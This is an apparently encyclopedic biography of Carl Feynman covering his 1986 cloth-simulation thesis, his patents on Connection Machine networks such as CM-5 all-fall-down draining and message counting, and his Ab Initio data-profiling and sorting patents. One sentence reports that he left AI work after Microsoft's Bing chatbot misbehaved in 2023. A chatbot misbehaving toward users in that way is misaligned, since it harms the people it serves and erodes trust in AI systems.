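# Carl Feynman: career and work in computing and AI

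## Education at MIT and the thesis on simulating cloth

Carl Feynman, the son of the physicist Richard Feynman, is an American computer scientist and engineer who has worked on supercomputers, robots, artificial intelligence (AI) and business software. He arrived at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1979 and took a bachelor's degree in philosophy. As an undergraduate, he helped a graduate student, Danny Hillis, plan a new kind of computer. In 1983 Hillis and Sheryl Handler founded Thinking Machines Corporation, a Massachusetts supercomputer company, to build the computer, which Feynman helped design. MIT issued his master's thesis in 1987. He later worked on software for processing large business datasets. In 2023, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot misbehaved, he gave up his AI work because he thought it was leading to disaster.

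Feynman's thesis, papers and patents establish dates, titles and co-workers, although a patent that lists him as an inventor doesn't show how much of the invention was his. The main source for his motives and much of the order of events is his own account, given in comments on LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and AI risk, and in an interview that the podcast host Liron Shapira recorded with him at a conference in 2025. Shapira credits him with four and a half decades in AI engineering, but that period starts in about 1980, when Feynman was still a new undergraduate, and must include a good deal of work that was not AI.

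### Philosophy, electrical engineering and Hillis's machine

Feynman told Shapira that he turned to philosophy as a rebellious teenager. The choice was also practical, he said, because philosophy left more room for electives than any other major, and he used that room for electrical engineering courses. In *Richard Feynman and the Connection Machine* (1989), Hillis independently recalls that Carl began studying computing at MIT in the late 1970s, which is consistent with the date of his arrival.

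Hillis was then working at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. He names Carl as one of the undergraduates who helped him with his thesis project, but does not describe what Carl did. The aim was a computer fast enough for commonsense reasoning, with a million tiny processors and a network to carry messages between them. Hillis called it the Connection Machine.

A computer of this sort, in which many processors work on one problem at the same time, is a parallel computer. A conventional machine of the period had one processor, which fetched data from memory and carried out one instruction after another. That worked well for payroll but less well for commonsense reasoning. To judge whether a glass will break if it rolls off a table, for example, a program needs a few facts about glass, floors and falling, which are stored among a great many irrelevant ones. A single processor may have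 to go through all of these one at a time, so the program gets slower as it gains facts. If each fact has its own small processor, the machine can check all the facts against the question at once. The network connects these processors because a conclusion usually depends on several facts together.

Feynman says he "went into AI in grad school" and that he studied at MIT's Media Lab. MIT's catalogue lists his degree as a Master of Science in electrical engineering and computer science. His thesis, *Modeling the appearance of cloth* (1987), is about computer graphics rather than AI. It is 114 leaves long, and David Zeltzer was the adviser. Its copyright date is 1986, and later researchers generally cite it under that year.

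### Cloth as a problem of least energy

The problem is to find the shape a piece of cloth settles into when it hangs from something or lies over something. In 1986 Jerry Weil took a geometric approach, drawing hanging cloth with catenaries, the curves a heavy cable makes between two supports, which follow the equation y = a cosh(x/a). The method gives plausible folds, but the University of North Carolina course slides *Overview of Cloth Modeling and Simulation* (2009) note that it works only for hanging cloth. It therefore can't model a tablecloth lying over a ball.

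Feynman used mechanics to simulate cloth. A sheet at rest has a shape whose energy no small movement would lower, so a program that can compute the energy of any shape can look for the resting one. He modeled the cloth as a continuous sheet, very thin for its width, that resists bending much as sheet metal does, but far more weakly. Pritchard (2003) calls this a thin-plate flexure model in *Cloth Parameters and Motion Capture*.

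A computer cannot handle infinitely many points, so the program represents the cloth as a rectangular grid of points. Each point has three coordinates, so a 50 by 50 grid takes 7,500 numbers. The energy at a point depends on its position relative to the eight points around it. The four diagonal neighbours are useful because when a square cell leans into a diamond, its diagonals change length but its sides do not. A model that used only the neighbours above, below, left and right could miss this distortion.

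In general form the energy of the cloth is

E = k₁S + k₂B + k₃G

where S measures stretching, B bending and G height against gravity, each summed over all the points. The constants k₁, k₂ and k₃ set the character of the fabric. Canvas has a large k₂ and chiffon a small one. Only the ratios between them affect the resting shape, since doubling all three doubles the energy of every shape and leaves the lowest one where it was.

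The simplest term is gravitational energy, which is mass times gravitational acceleration times height. According to Pritchard, Feynman invented his own expressions for internal strain and bending. In later work, these energies are usually proportional to the square of the deformation. In the UNC slides, which describe a well-known 1998 method, each energy is half a stiffness constant times the square of a departure from the rest state. In 2005 lecture slides from the University of British Columbia (UBC), the bending energy at a fold is proportional to the square of its angle for small angles.

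Those textbook forms are enough for an example with three points. A narrow strip has its two ends pinned at the same height, two units apart, with one free point in the middle. Each half has a natural length of 1. If the middle sags by a distance d, each half stretches to √(1 + d²), and the strip turns through an angle of 2 arctan d at the middle. If the stretching stiffness is 100, the bending stiffness is 1, and the middle point has a weight of 1, the total stretching energy is 100(√(1 + d²) − 1)². Bending adds half the square of the angle, and gravity subtracts d.

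| Sag d | Stretching | Bending | Gravity | Total energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.0199 | −0.1000 | −0.0776 |
| 0.158 | 0.0154 | 0.0491 | −0.1580 | −0.0935 |
| 0.2 | 0.0392 | 0.0779 | −0.2000 | −0.0829 |
| 0.3 | 0.1939 | 0.1699 | −0.3000 | 0.0638 |

The strip rests at a sag of about 0.158, where the total is lowest. A strip with no bending stiffness would sag to 0.218, while one ten times as stiff would sag only to 0.025 and look like card.

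A table is enough to find one unknown, but with 7,500 the program needs a rule for improving a guess. According to the UNC slides, that rule is steepest descent. The program works out how the energy changes with each coordinate, then moves every coordinate a little in the direction that lowers the energy. In the example, the strip starts flat and each move is a tenth of the slope. The slope at d = 0 is −1, so the first move takes the sag to 0.100. The slope there is −0.506, so the second move takes it to 0.151. The third overshoots slightly, to 0.159, and the fourth settles on 0.158.

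Pritchard describes the search differently, as a multigrid method. The two descriptions are compatible, since a multigrid method can use steepest descent at each level, though neither source connects them. Plain descent is slow on large grids because each point responds only to its neighbours. Small wrinkles smooth out within a few rounds, but the effect of a pinned corner spreads one grid cell at a time, so a broad sag takes very many rounds to form. A multigrid method also works on coarse grids, where the corner is only a few cells from the centre and the broad shape emerges quickly. The fine grid supplies the detail.

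Feynman demonstrated the program on hanging cloth and on cloth draped over a sphere. The sphere is the more significant example because Weil's curves could not represent cloth draped that way.

### What later researchers made of it

The thesis drew attention quickly for a student's work. *Elastically deformable models* (1987), an influential paper by Terzopoulos, Platt and colleagues on simulating flexible objects, cited it alongside Weil's method and called Feynman's thin-plate model the more sophisticated of the two.

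Breen, House and Wozny made the strongest claim for the thesis in *Predicting the Drape of Woven Cloth Using Interacting Particles* (1994), where they wrote that Feynman had "developed the first true physically-based cloth model". The claim appears in a survey of computer animation and holds within that field. They also note that textile engineers had applied the theory of sheets, shells and plates to draping cloth since a 1978 study by Shanahan, Lloyd and Hearle. Credit varies even within graphics. Pritchard says that Terzopoulos and his co-authors introduced cloth simulation to the graphics community in 1987, then describes Feynman's 1986 thesis. The difference may be due to publication, since a master's thesis on microfiche reaches fewer people than a conference paper.

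Feynman's method finds the shape in which cloth comes to rest, but its search does not follow the path that falling cloth would take. Terzopoulos and his co-authors instead wrote differential equations of motion, with mass and damping, and solved them step by step through time. The UNC slides list a waving flag and a piece of cloth tearing apart among their examples.

Breen and colleagues also criticized continuum models in general, without naming Feynman. These models treat cloth as a uniform sheet, and they had done poorly at reproducing the folds and buckles of particular fabrics. Breen and colleagues argued that cloth is a mechanism of threads held together only by friction. The threads are not much smaller than the cells of a typical simulation grid, so averaging them into a smooth material loses much of what makes wool drape differently from cotton. The same survey describes Feynman's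 energy equations as coming from the theory of elastic shells, so the criticism also applies to his model.

They supported this with measurements from the Kawabata system, a standard set of fabric-testing equipment that bends or shears a sample 20 centimetres long and records the force required. Their samples of cotton, wool and a polyester-cotton blend resisted at first, then gave way more easily. The force followed a different curve as the cloth was released than as it was deformed. The cotton also bent quite differently in its two thread directions, because the threads in one direction were doubled. A bending energy proportional to the square of the angle, like the one in the example above, assumes that resistance grows in proportion to the bend, which is roughly true of real cloth only in the middle of its range. This is why, on their account, continuum models look reasonably like cloth,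 though matching a particular cloth is harder.

Their own model put a particle at each crossing of the threads and took its bending and shearing energies from the Kawabata curves. For stretching, they used a penalty that rises with the fifth power of the extension, reasoning that threads hardly stretch when a cloth drapes under its own weight. The simulated drapes matched photographs of the real fabrics well enough to tell the three apart. The group's examples took three days to a week on an IBM workstation, according to the UNC slides.

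Pritchard was not persuaded by the theory behind it. A model with a particle for every thread crossing would be too large to compute, and the large tablecloth in the group's demonstrations had a grid of only 51 by 51, far fewer points than a tablecloth has crossings. Each particle therefore stood for a patch of material, as a grid point does in a continuum model. The objection seems right, which leaves the measured curves as the real advance. Pritchard also observes that the group minimised its energy functions in much the way Feynman had. The 1998 method in the UNC slides, by David Baraff and Andrew Witkin, still derives its forces from energy functions, and it could animate moving clothes with as many as 8,800 points.

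## Designing the Connection Machine computers

Thinking Machines Corporation sold a series of parallel supercomputers under the name Connection Machine, and Feynman worked on the first design and the last major one. The CM-1, announced in 1986, had up to 65,536 very simple processors that carried out the same instruction together. The CM-5, which followed in 1991, had fewer processors, but each was a complete commercial microprocessor. Five patents and one paper, all joint work, document his part in these machines.

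### Many processors on one chip

Hillis (1985) explained the reasoning behind the CM-1 in his doctoral thesis, *The Connection Machine*. He estimated that the processor in a large conventional computer of the time took up two or three percent of the silicon, and that almost all the rest was memory that sat idle at any instant. Adding memory made the imbalance worse, because the data still had to pass through one processor. He proposed splitting the memory among a great many small processors. For example, with one processor for each point of a 1,000 by 1,000 image, the machine could average every point's four neighbours in the time of four operations, even though the job takes four million operations in total.

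US patent 4,709,327, *Parallel processor/memory circuit* (1987), describes a chip for such a machine. Feynman is one of its eight named inventors. The others include Hillis, Thomas Knight, Alan Bawden, Brewster Kahle and David Chapman, according to Patent Leaderboard's list of Feynman's patents, *Carl Richard Feynman*.

The chip's many processors each have their own memory but share one instruction decoder. For each instruction, the chip reads from the same place in every memory at once. Meanwhile, the decoder turns the instruction into a table with the correct output for every possible combination of inputs, and broadcasts the table to all the processors. Each processor uses its own data to pick an entry, so processors with different data produce different results from the same instruction, and none needs its own circuits for interpreting instructions.

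To add two binary numbers, for example, a processor starts at the right-hand column and works left. Each column has three input bits, one from each number and one carried from the column before. These bits have eight possible combinations, so two tables of eight entries are enough, one for the sum and one for the new carry.

| First bit | Second bit | Carry in | Sum | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
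| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A processor with the bits 1 and 1 and no carry looks up a sum of 0 and a carry of 1. Meanwhile, its neighbor may have 1 and 0 and no carry, and look up a sum of 1. Adding 32-bit numbers this way takes 32 rounds, which is slow for a single sum, but 65,536 processors finish 65,536 sums together. With a different pair of tables, the same circuits can subtract or compare numbers.

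### The name "Carl Feyman" and his years at the company

Wikipedia's *Thinking Machines Corporation* says the CM-1 had 16 processors on each chip, so a full machine of 65,536 processors needed 4,096 chips. *Final Report*, an MIT course paper on the company, describes a hypercube arrangement, which suits 4,096 chips because that number is 2 to the twelfth power. In a 12-dimensional hypercube, each chip has a 12-digit binary address and a wire to each of the 12 chips whose addresses differ from its own in one digit. A message can reach any chip in at most 12 steps by correcting one digit at a time. The difficulty is fitting 24,576 connections into a three-dimensional cabinet.

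Patent Leaderboard's *Top Inventors at Thinking Machines 1989* lists "Carl Feyman", almost certainly a misspelling of Carl Feynman, as an inventor on a patent. Patent Leaderboard's *Brewster Kahle* identifies the patent as number 4,805,091, on connecting processors in a "hyper-dimensional array". The other inventors are Tamiko Thiel, Richard Clayton, Hillis and Kahle. Photographs by Thiel, who worked on the design of the machine's case, show Feynman with all four of them beside a CM-1 prototype. The set also includes a prototype of the 12-dimensional cabling.

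Thiel's captions date the photographs to about a year before the launch in April 1986, so Carl Feynman was involved by about the spring of 1985, before he finished his master's thesis. In 1993 she wrote for Ars Electronica, an art and technology festival, that Hillis, Kahle and Carl Feynman were the computer scientists whose visions of the machine had influenced her most. They spoke of it as a "cerebral starship" or an electronic society in constant flux. Her account is the only description by a colleague of what Carl Feynman contributed to the CM-1, and it concerns the machine's appearance.

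His departure is harder to date. The CM-5 paper of November 1992 lists him at the company's address. Its footnotes give outside positions for two of his co-authors but none for him, so he was probably still on the staff. His patents don't show when he left, because patents take years to issue. Three of his Thinking Machines patents came out after the company's bankruptcy in August 1994, the last of them in 1997. The safest dates for his time there are therefore 1985 or earlier to 1992 or later.

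### Three networks for the CM-5

The CM-1 and CM-2 lost time whenever their processors had different things to do. If half the processors needed one piece of code and half needed another, the machine ran the two pieces in turn, leaving half the processors idle each time. The CM-5 did not have this restriction. In *The Network Architecture of the Connection Machine CM-5* (1992), Leiserson, Abuhamdeh and eleven co-authors, including Feynman, explained that each processor ran its own copy of the program and could follow its own branch.

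A CM-5 had between 32 and 16,384 nodes. Each node contained a SPARC microprocessor, 32 megabytes of memory and a unit that could do 128 million arithmetic operations a second. The largest version would have filled a space 30 metres square and done more than a trillion operations a second. Because the company used standard microprocessors, its engineers could concentrate on the arithmetic units and the three networks.

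The data network carried messages between nodes. The control network handled operations that involved all the nodes, such as broadcasting a program or holding every processor at a given line of code until the last one arrived. It could also compute running totals. If eight nodes held the values 3, 2, 0, 4, 2, 6, 5 and 8, one operation gave each node the sum of the values before its own: 0, 3, 5, 5, 9, 11, 17 and 22. If the values are the lengths of eight lists, each total is the position where that node should start writing its list so that the lists are stored end to end.

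The diagnostic network, which users never saw, let engineers test the hardware without relying on the parts under test. Its addresses used the digits 0, 1 and B, for "both". The address 00B10B selected units 4, 5, 12 and 13, so engineers could run the same test on identical parts in parallel. Testing a full machine's tens of thousands of chips in a single chain would have taken far too long.

### How a message crosses the data network

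The data network was a fat-tree, a branching network with more capacity near the root than near the leaves. In an ordinary tree, the few links at the top must carry all the traffic between the two halves. *Randomized Routing on Fat-Trees* (Greenberg and Leiserson, 1986) described a randomized method for sending messages through fat-trees more than a year before work on the CM-5 began.

The nodes were at the bottom of the tree, and router chips filled the levels above. A message climbed to the lowest point above both its sender and its receiver, then came down. If the nodes are numbered in base four, each digit gives one of four branches. Node 27 is 123 in base four, and node 30 is 132. Both numbers begin with 1, so the two nodes are in the same group of 16, and a message from node 27 to node 30 climbs only two levels. It then comes down by branch 3 and branch 2.

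As a message travelled up the network, each router chip chose at random among the upward links that no other message was blocking. On the way down, each chip had only one path to the message's destination. A message crossing a group of 1,024 nodes had 64 possible routes to the top from each of its sender's two links, and the random choice spread traffic over these routes. Under a fixed rule, some patterns of messages would have crowded onto the same few links. Programmers on other machines had to write their software to avoid such patterns.

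Each link carried 20 megabytes a second in each direction, and each node had two links, so a node could send 40 megabytes a second. A group of 16 nodes could therefore send a total of 640 megabytes a second, but only eight links led out of the group, with a total capacity of 160. If all 16 nodes sent messages outside the group at once, each node's share was 10 megabytes a second. The same calculation applies to groups of other sizes.

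| Nodes in group | Links out of group | Total capacity (megabytes a second) | Share per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 4 | 80 | 20 |
| 16 | 8 | 160 | 10 |
| 64 | 32 | 640 | 10 |
| 1,024 | 512 | 10,240 | 10 |

The share falls in the first two levels because each router chip there used only two upward links. Chips at higher levels used four upward links, equal to their number of downward links, so the share falls no further. The designers chose these numbers after weighing the cost of wires, pins and cables.

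Real programs got less than this. With random traffic, in which each node sent to a partner anywhere in the machine, Leiserson and colleagues measured a little over 4 megabytes a second per node, against a raw share of 10. With local traffic between neighbours on a grid, they measured 15, against a limit of 40. Congestion inside the network probably contributed more to the drop from 10 to 4 than message overhead or processor time did. A full message carried 20 bytes of data and roughly four of addresses, error checks and other overhead, which reduces 10 only to a little over 8. The measurements also include the time that processors spent putting messages into the network and taking them out, but the same processors reached 15 with local traffic.

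### Clearing the network between users

A node's two links led into separate, unconnected halves of the data network. This prevented a jam that could occur when every node requested a value from another and some received more requests than they could store. Those nodes had to stop accepting messages until they sent some replies, but if replies and requests needed the same links, neither could move. On the CM-5, requests could travel through one half and replies through the other. Every node that had requested a value had room for it, so the replies always got through, and the waiting requests could then move too.

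Sharing a machine among several people created a separate problem. The system ran each user's program for a short time before switching to the next, and messages were usually still in the network when it switched. It could not wait for them to arrive, because a faulty program might have permanently jammed its own traffic. The designers considered removing and discarding the messages, but every program would then have had to keep saving its work so that it could recreate them. Emptying the network would also have taken longer on larger machines if all the messages were bound for one node.

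Their solution was "all-fall-down" mode, in which each router chip ignored the messages' addresses and sent them straight down in a fixed pattern that spread them evenly over the nodes. Each node received a few messages, most of them meant for other nodes, and the system stored these with the rest of the interrupted program. When the program's turn came again, the nodes sent the messages back into the network. Each falling message was marked, and any chip that received a marked message sent it further down, so the chips did not have to switch modes at the same instant.

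*Digital Computer for Determining a Combined Tag Value from Tag Values* (Kuszmaul, Leiserson and colleagues, 1997), a patent that also names Feynman as an inventor, explains why a message that has fallen to the wrong node can still reach the right one later. Each message carries the number of levels it has to climb and a list of the branches to take on the way down. Normally the chips reduce the number and remove branches from the list as the message descends, but in all-fall-down mode they leave both unchanged.

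If the switch comes when the message from node 123 to node 132 has just reached the top of its climb, the message might fall to node 112 with its instructions still reading "up two levels, then branches 3 and 2". Node 112 is in the same group of 16, so when it sends the message on, the same instructions lead to node 132. If the message had already taken branch 3, its instructions would read "up one level, then branch 2". It could then fall only to one of the four nodes whose numbers begin with 13, and the shorter instructions are correct from any of those.

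Patent number 5,390,298, issued in 1995, appears to be the one for this mechanism. It lists seven inventors, including Feynman, and its title refers to an arrangement for "quickly draining messages" from the router. The 1997 patent is a division of it, so the two claim different inventions from one original application. In their shared description, the draining arrangement is all-fall-down mode.

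### Counting messages to find the end

Programs on the CM-5 typically alternated between calculating and exchanging results. A processor had to receive all the messages sent to it before starting its next calculation. It often could not determine how many were coming, and some could still be on their way when its inbox was empty.

The CM-5 dealt with this by counting messages. Each node kept a counter that went up by one when it sent a message and down by one when it received one. Once every processor had finished sending, the control network repeatedly added up all the counters until the total reached zero, then notified every processor that it could continue.

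A case with four nodes shows why the total is needed.

| Node | Sent | Received | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All | 5 | 4 | 1 |

One message is still in the network. No single counter shows this, and D's counter is already zero even though the missing message may be for D. Every sender must also have finished, because the total could otherwise briefly reach zero between messages. Leiserson and colleagues compared the method to Kirchhoff's current law, which says that the electric current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out. The method also let the system detect hardware faults that destroyed or created messages. If a fault destroyed a message, the total never reached zero, and if a fault created one, a message arrived after the count had finished.

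In the main claim of patent 5,680,550, from 1997, Kuszmaul and colleagues describe a counter at each node and a network that combines the counts to show how many messages have yet to arrive. The "tag value" in the patent's title is a label on each message that lets the counters include some kinds of message and leave out others. The inventors add that the same total can show when the network is empty after all-fall-down mode, at which point the next user's program can start.

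A third patent, number 5,530,809 (1996), lists Feynman and eight others. Its title describes a router with an arrangement for "redirecting messages", which could refer either to how the CM-5 redirected messages in all-fall-down mode or to its ability to send them around a broken chip.

### From simulation to bankruptcy

Work on the CM-5 began in late 1987. After running simulations, the team chose a fat-tree by January 1988, and by May they had designed most of the logic of the data network. In early 1988 someone proposed giving each processor its own program, but the company kept other designs in reserve and did not commit to the idea until May 1989.

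In May 1990, the team sent the chip designs for all the main parts of the networks to be manufactured. The last chips came back in September, and within two days the engineers had a two-node machine running its operating system. The company applied for the original patent on 3 October. It had a 64-node machine by the end of the year and a 544-node machine in May 1991. In August, it shipped the larger machine to the Minnesota Supercomputer Center for the US Army's research centre there. The company announced the machine publicly in October 1991.

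It is impossible to say how much of this was Feynman's work. The paper lists its thirteen authors alphabetically after Leiserson and does not specify what each contributed. Its acknowledgments describe specific tasks only for people who were not authors, such as Ken Crouch, who helped design and test the data network's protocols. Feynman's three CM-5 patents, shared with Kuszmaul, Leiserson, Shaw-Wen Yang and Hillis, do not specify each inventor's contribution either. But all three concern the movement of messages, so it is reasonable to infer that he worked mainly on the data network and its connections to the nodes. He can't have invented the fat-tree itself, because Leiserson had been publishing on fat-trees since 1985.

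The CM-5 went on sale as Thinking Machines' finances were worsening. According to Wikipedia, the company became profitable in 1989 with help from contracts with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and took in $65 million the following year, more than any other maker of parallel supercomputers. DARPA cut its purchases in 1991 after critics complained that the agency was subsidising the company at the expense of rivals such as Cray and IBM. By 1992 the company was losing money again, and Handler lost her job as chief executive. Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy in August 1994, and Sun Microsystems bought its hardware business.

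## Business data software and other engineering work

The years after Thinking Machines are the least documented part of Feynman's career. The CM-5 paper of November 1992 shows he was at the company. Apart from patents describing his work on the CM-5, the next dated document is a patent application of September 2003. He names no employers in his interview with Shapira.

By his own account, Feynman was a chip designer for many years, though not in this century, and also worked on computer vision. He told Shapira that he had built big computers and robots and had worked on "various kinds of AI" and large parallel-processing problems. He gave no dates for any of this work. He may have done all of the chip design at Thinking Machines or continued it elsewhere in the 1990s, and he could have built the robots in almost any period. The only career decision he dates to these years is from 2001, when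 he considered joining the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's plan to build an AI. He was enthusiastic for a while but did not take part.

### Ten patents at Ab Initio

After a gap, the next records of Feynman's work concern Ab Initio, a Massachusetts company that sells software for processing large business datasets. Former Thinking Machines staff founded the company. Patent Leaderboard lists ten Ab Initio patents that name Feynman as an inventor. They fall into four groups.

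| Subject | Patents | Co-inventors | First application | Issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data profiling | 4 | Joel Gould, Paul Bay | September 2003 | 2010 (two), 2014, 2016 |
| Generating test data | 1 | None | June 2009 | 2016 |
| Sorting and full buffers | 4 | Craig Stanfill | February 2011 | 2013, 2014, 2015 (two) |
| Converting rules | 1 | Ian Schechter, David Fournier | March 2013 | 2019 |

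Feynman probably worked at Ab Initio by 2003 and was still there ten years later, since employees usually sign their inventions over to their employer. But the patents do not give his employment dates, and a consultant could also have signed over an invention.

### Counting every value

Companies often have to use data they don't fully understand, such as a file from a business partner or tables from an old computer system. *Functional dependency data profiling* (Gould, Feynman and Bay, 2010) describes software that examines such data before a company uses it.

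The data consists of records, such as one for each customer, with fields such as title, city and postcode. The software splits every record into pairs of a field and a value, one pair for each field, and then counts the identical pairs. If 4,000 customers live in Boston, the result is a single line: city, Boston, 4,000. The inventors call the full set of counts a census.

This job suits a parallel computer. Each processor counts the pairs in its own share of the records. The software then regroups the partial counts so that all those for Boston reach the same processor, which adds them up.

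From the census, the software works out the smallest, largest and most common values in each field, an average if the values are numbers, and a histogram. It stores these as a profile, which other programs can use. In one of the inventors' examples, a company expects the titles Mr., Mrs. and Dr., but the profile shows that Ms. and Msr. are common too. A user adds Ms. to the valid titles and tells the software to change Msr. to Mrs. The program that loads the data then makes that change throughout. A company could also profile a partner's file each month and hold the file back if the share of some normally steady value had changed by more than 10 percent.

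In *Data profiling*, Gould, Feynman and Bay (2014) describe their invention as the whole sequence of reading the data, summarising it, storing the summary, and using the summary when processing the data.

### Finding that one field determines another

Two customers with the same postcode should normally live in the same city. Database specialists call this a functional dependency, which means that the value of one field determines the value of another. Real data contains mistakes, so useful software must also detect dependencies that hold in most records but not all.

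Suppose a file lists 12 customers and has the wrong city for one of them. The software counts how often each postcode occurs with each city.

| Postcode | City | Records |
|---|---|---|
| 02138 | Cambridge | 3 |
| 02139 | Cambridge | 4 |
| 02139 | Lexington | 1 |
| 02421 | Lexington | 4 |

For each postcode, the software finds the most common city. It counts the records with that city as good and the rest as exceptions. Postcode 02139 has one exception among its five records, and the other postcodes have none. One exception in 12 records is an exception rate of 8.3 percent. If the user has set a limit of 10 percent, the software reports that postcode determines city.

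The reverse does not hold. Four of Cambridge's seven records have its most common postcode, so the other three are exceptions. Lexington adds a fourth, making the exception rate 4/12, or 33 percent.

Gould and colleagues get the same totals from their example of 12 records of American postcodes and states. Their exception comes from the code 00000, which stands for an unknown postcode and appears once with Florida and once with Texas. Exceptions can therefore come from missing data as well as from mistakes.

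Some dependencies are meaningless, such as when a customer number determines every other field only because each customer has a different one. A dependency with a few exceptions can also arise by chance. In the inventors' example, 12 people have 11 different surnames, and 11 of the people are American and one is Canadian. Surname appears to determine citizenship even if the two columns are shuffled at random, because no arrangement produces more than one exception. The software uses the census to leave out pairs of fields that would probably pass by chance.

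It can also use the census to skip pairs that are certain to fail. In the table above, Cambridge occurs seven times and no postcode occurs more than five times, so at least two of the 12 records must be exceptions to any rule that city determines postcode. That number of exceptions is over the limit. Such shortcuts save a lot of work, because a table with 100 fields has 9,900 ordered pairs to test.

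The basic idea was already known in 2003. The patent's references include a 1999 paper on TANE, an algorithm for finding exact and approximate functional dependencies. The patent's main claim is narrower, covering a procedure that splits the records into parts, counts the values in each part, combines the counts and looks for the most common values.

A related patent, *Joint field profiling*, concerns pairs of fields that may be in different tables. If customer 17 occurs once in a table of customers and 40 times in a table of orders, matching the tables on that number produces 1 × 40 = 40 combined records. The software can calculate this from two lines of the census without rereading the tables. If more than 99 percent of the customer numbers in the orders table also occur in the customer table, and more than 99 percent of the customer table's numbers are unique, the software reports that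 the orders probably refer to the customers.

Researchers call this kind of work data mining. The software only counts values and compares the counts with limits that people chose, so it isn't AI in the usual sense.

### Sorting data that keeps arriving

Craig Stanfill, Feynman's co-inventor on four patents, had also worked at Thinking Machines. Their patents deal with streams of data in which most records arrive in order but a few are late, such as telephone records sorted by the time each call ended. An ordinary sort needs all the records before it can produce the first one, so it can't sort a stream that never ends.

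*Sorting* (Stanfill and Feynman, 2015) describes a program that keeps incoming records in order in a buffer, an area of memory for waiting data. After each arrival, the program checks that the difference between the smallest and largest values in the buffer is within a limit. Their patent on what to do when the buffer fills, *Managing buffer conditions through sorting* (2013), uses the same condition. If the limit is four hours, the arrival of a call that ended at 3 p.m. makes the program output every call that ended by 11 a.m. If a record arrives after its place in the output has passed, the program discards it or handles it separately. A higher limit catches more late records, but it also delays the output and takes more memory.

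Nobody can be sure how many records will fall within four hours. If too many do, the buffer runs out of room, and the program may slow down, stop, or write into memory set aside for something else. The buffer can still fill when the records are sorted, but sorting identifies the ones the program will not need for the longest time. The program moves those to a second buffer, usually on a slower disk, and replaces them with a marker containing the smallest value it moved.

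The inventors' example has a buffer with room for ten numbers and a limit of 20. The number in parentheses is the marker.

| Arrival | In memory | On disk | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 14, 17 | None | None |
| 16 | 0, 1, 6, 7, 8, (9), 16 | 9, 10, 11, 14, 17 | None |
| 20 | 1, 6, 7, 8, (9), 16, 20 | 9, 10, 11, 14, 17 | 0 |
| 29 | 10, 11, 14, 16, 17, 20, 29 | None | 1, 6, 7, 8, 9 |

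When 16 arrives, the buffer is full, so the program moves the larger half to disk. When 20 arrives, the difference between the smallest and largest numbers reaches the limit of 20, so the program releases 0. When 29 arrives, it releases 1, 6, 7 and 8. The marker is next, and because 29 − 9 is 20, the program reads the numbers back from disk, merges them with the others and releases 9. The output stays in order, although 16 arrived after 17.

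Moving the larger half gives the program the most time before it has to use the disk again, and by then it has usually released enough numbers to make room. If it moved the smaller half instead, it would have to read those numbers back almost at once.

Stanfill and Feynman suggest storing the buffer as a skip list, a chain of records with extra links that jump over several at a time. A record that belongs next to the previous arrival goes in immediately, however long the chain is. A late record requires a search, which the extra links keep short. The method is therefore fastest on data that is already mostly in order. These patents are unrelated to AI.

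### Test data and insurance rules

Feynman is the sole inventor on only one of his patents, so it is the clearest evidence of his own work. The published application, *Generating Test Data* (Feynman, 2010), addresses a problem for programmers who write software that handles confidential records, such as bank customers' accounts. They need realistic data to test their programs, but the bank may not want them to see the real records.

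His solution uses the stored profiles from the earlier patents. For each field, the program builds a probability distribution from how many values fall in each range and how often the most common values occur. For example, suppose 300 of 1,000 withdrawals are between $0 and $50, and 120 of these are for exactly $20. To avoid counting the $20 withdrawals twice, the model gives $20 a probability of 12 percent and spreads only the remaining 18 percent over the rest of the range. The program then draws invented values at random from the distribution. It can also include the right proportion of invalid values, so that programmers can test how their software handles bad data.

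Feynman argues that the most common values are unlikely to be confidential, because private details are usually unique to one customer. This argument is weaker for the largest and smallest values, which the profile can also contain, because the highest salary in a company, for example, may well identify someone. The program also generates each field separately, so an invented customer could have a Boston postcode and a Texas address. Feynman notes that some versions could preserve dependencies between fields such as postcode and state.

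The US patent office classed this application under machine learning, but the granted patent, Feynman's *Generating test data* (2016), is classed under software testing and running programs. Like AI systems that generate text and images, the program fits a statistical model to data and produces new examples from it, but its model of a field is little more than a short list of counts, and few engineers would call it AI.

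Feynman, Schechter and Fournier (2019), in *Converting rules in data processing systems*, come closer to an older kind of AI. Their main example concerns two insurers that want to combine their systems. The first insurer's software goes through its rules in order and stops at the first one that applies:

1. A claim for drug X is covered if the patient has taken drug Y and is under 65.
2. A claim for drug X needs prior authorization.

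The second insurer's software checks every rule, in no particular order, and covers a claim only if no rule requires authorization. If the insurer simply copied the second rule into this software, every patient would need authorization for drug X, including those whom the first rule covers. The conversion therefore subtracts the first rule from the second. If X means that the claim is for drug X, Y that the patient has taken drug Y, and U that the patient is under 65, then

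X and not (X and Y and U) = (X and not Y) or (X and Y and not U)

The two rules on the right-hand side work in any order. A claim for drug X needs authorization if the patient has not taken drug Y, or if the patient has taken it but is 65 or older.

With hundreds of rules, such expressions become unmanageable. The program turns them into a binary decision diagram, a chart of yes-or-no tests in which each answer leads to another test or to a result. It rearranges the diagram to bring identical tests together, merges them, and removes branches that no claim could reach. In one example, this reduces a diagram from ten nodes to seven. The program can also use facts about the world, for example that nobody over 60 is under 50.

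The patent office classed this invention under reasoning with stored knowledge. Rules of this kind were the basis of expert systems, the main commercial form of AI in the 1980s. In this invention, however, people write the rules and the program only rearranges them. None of the ten patents, then, is for AI in the current sense. Feynman told Shapira that he kept doing AI work until the Bing chatbot appeared, so he must have done some that these patents do not cover.

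## Leaving AI work, and his work since

In 2001 Feynman considered helping to build a self-improving AI, and in 2023 he gave up AI work altogether. Nearly all the dates in between come from his memory, and some are approximate.

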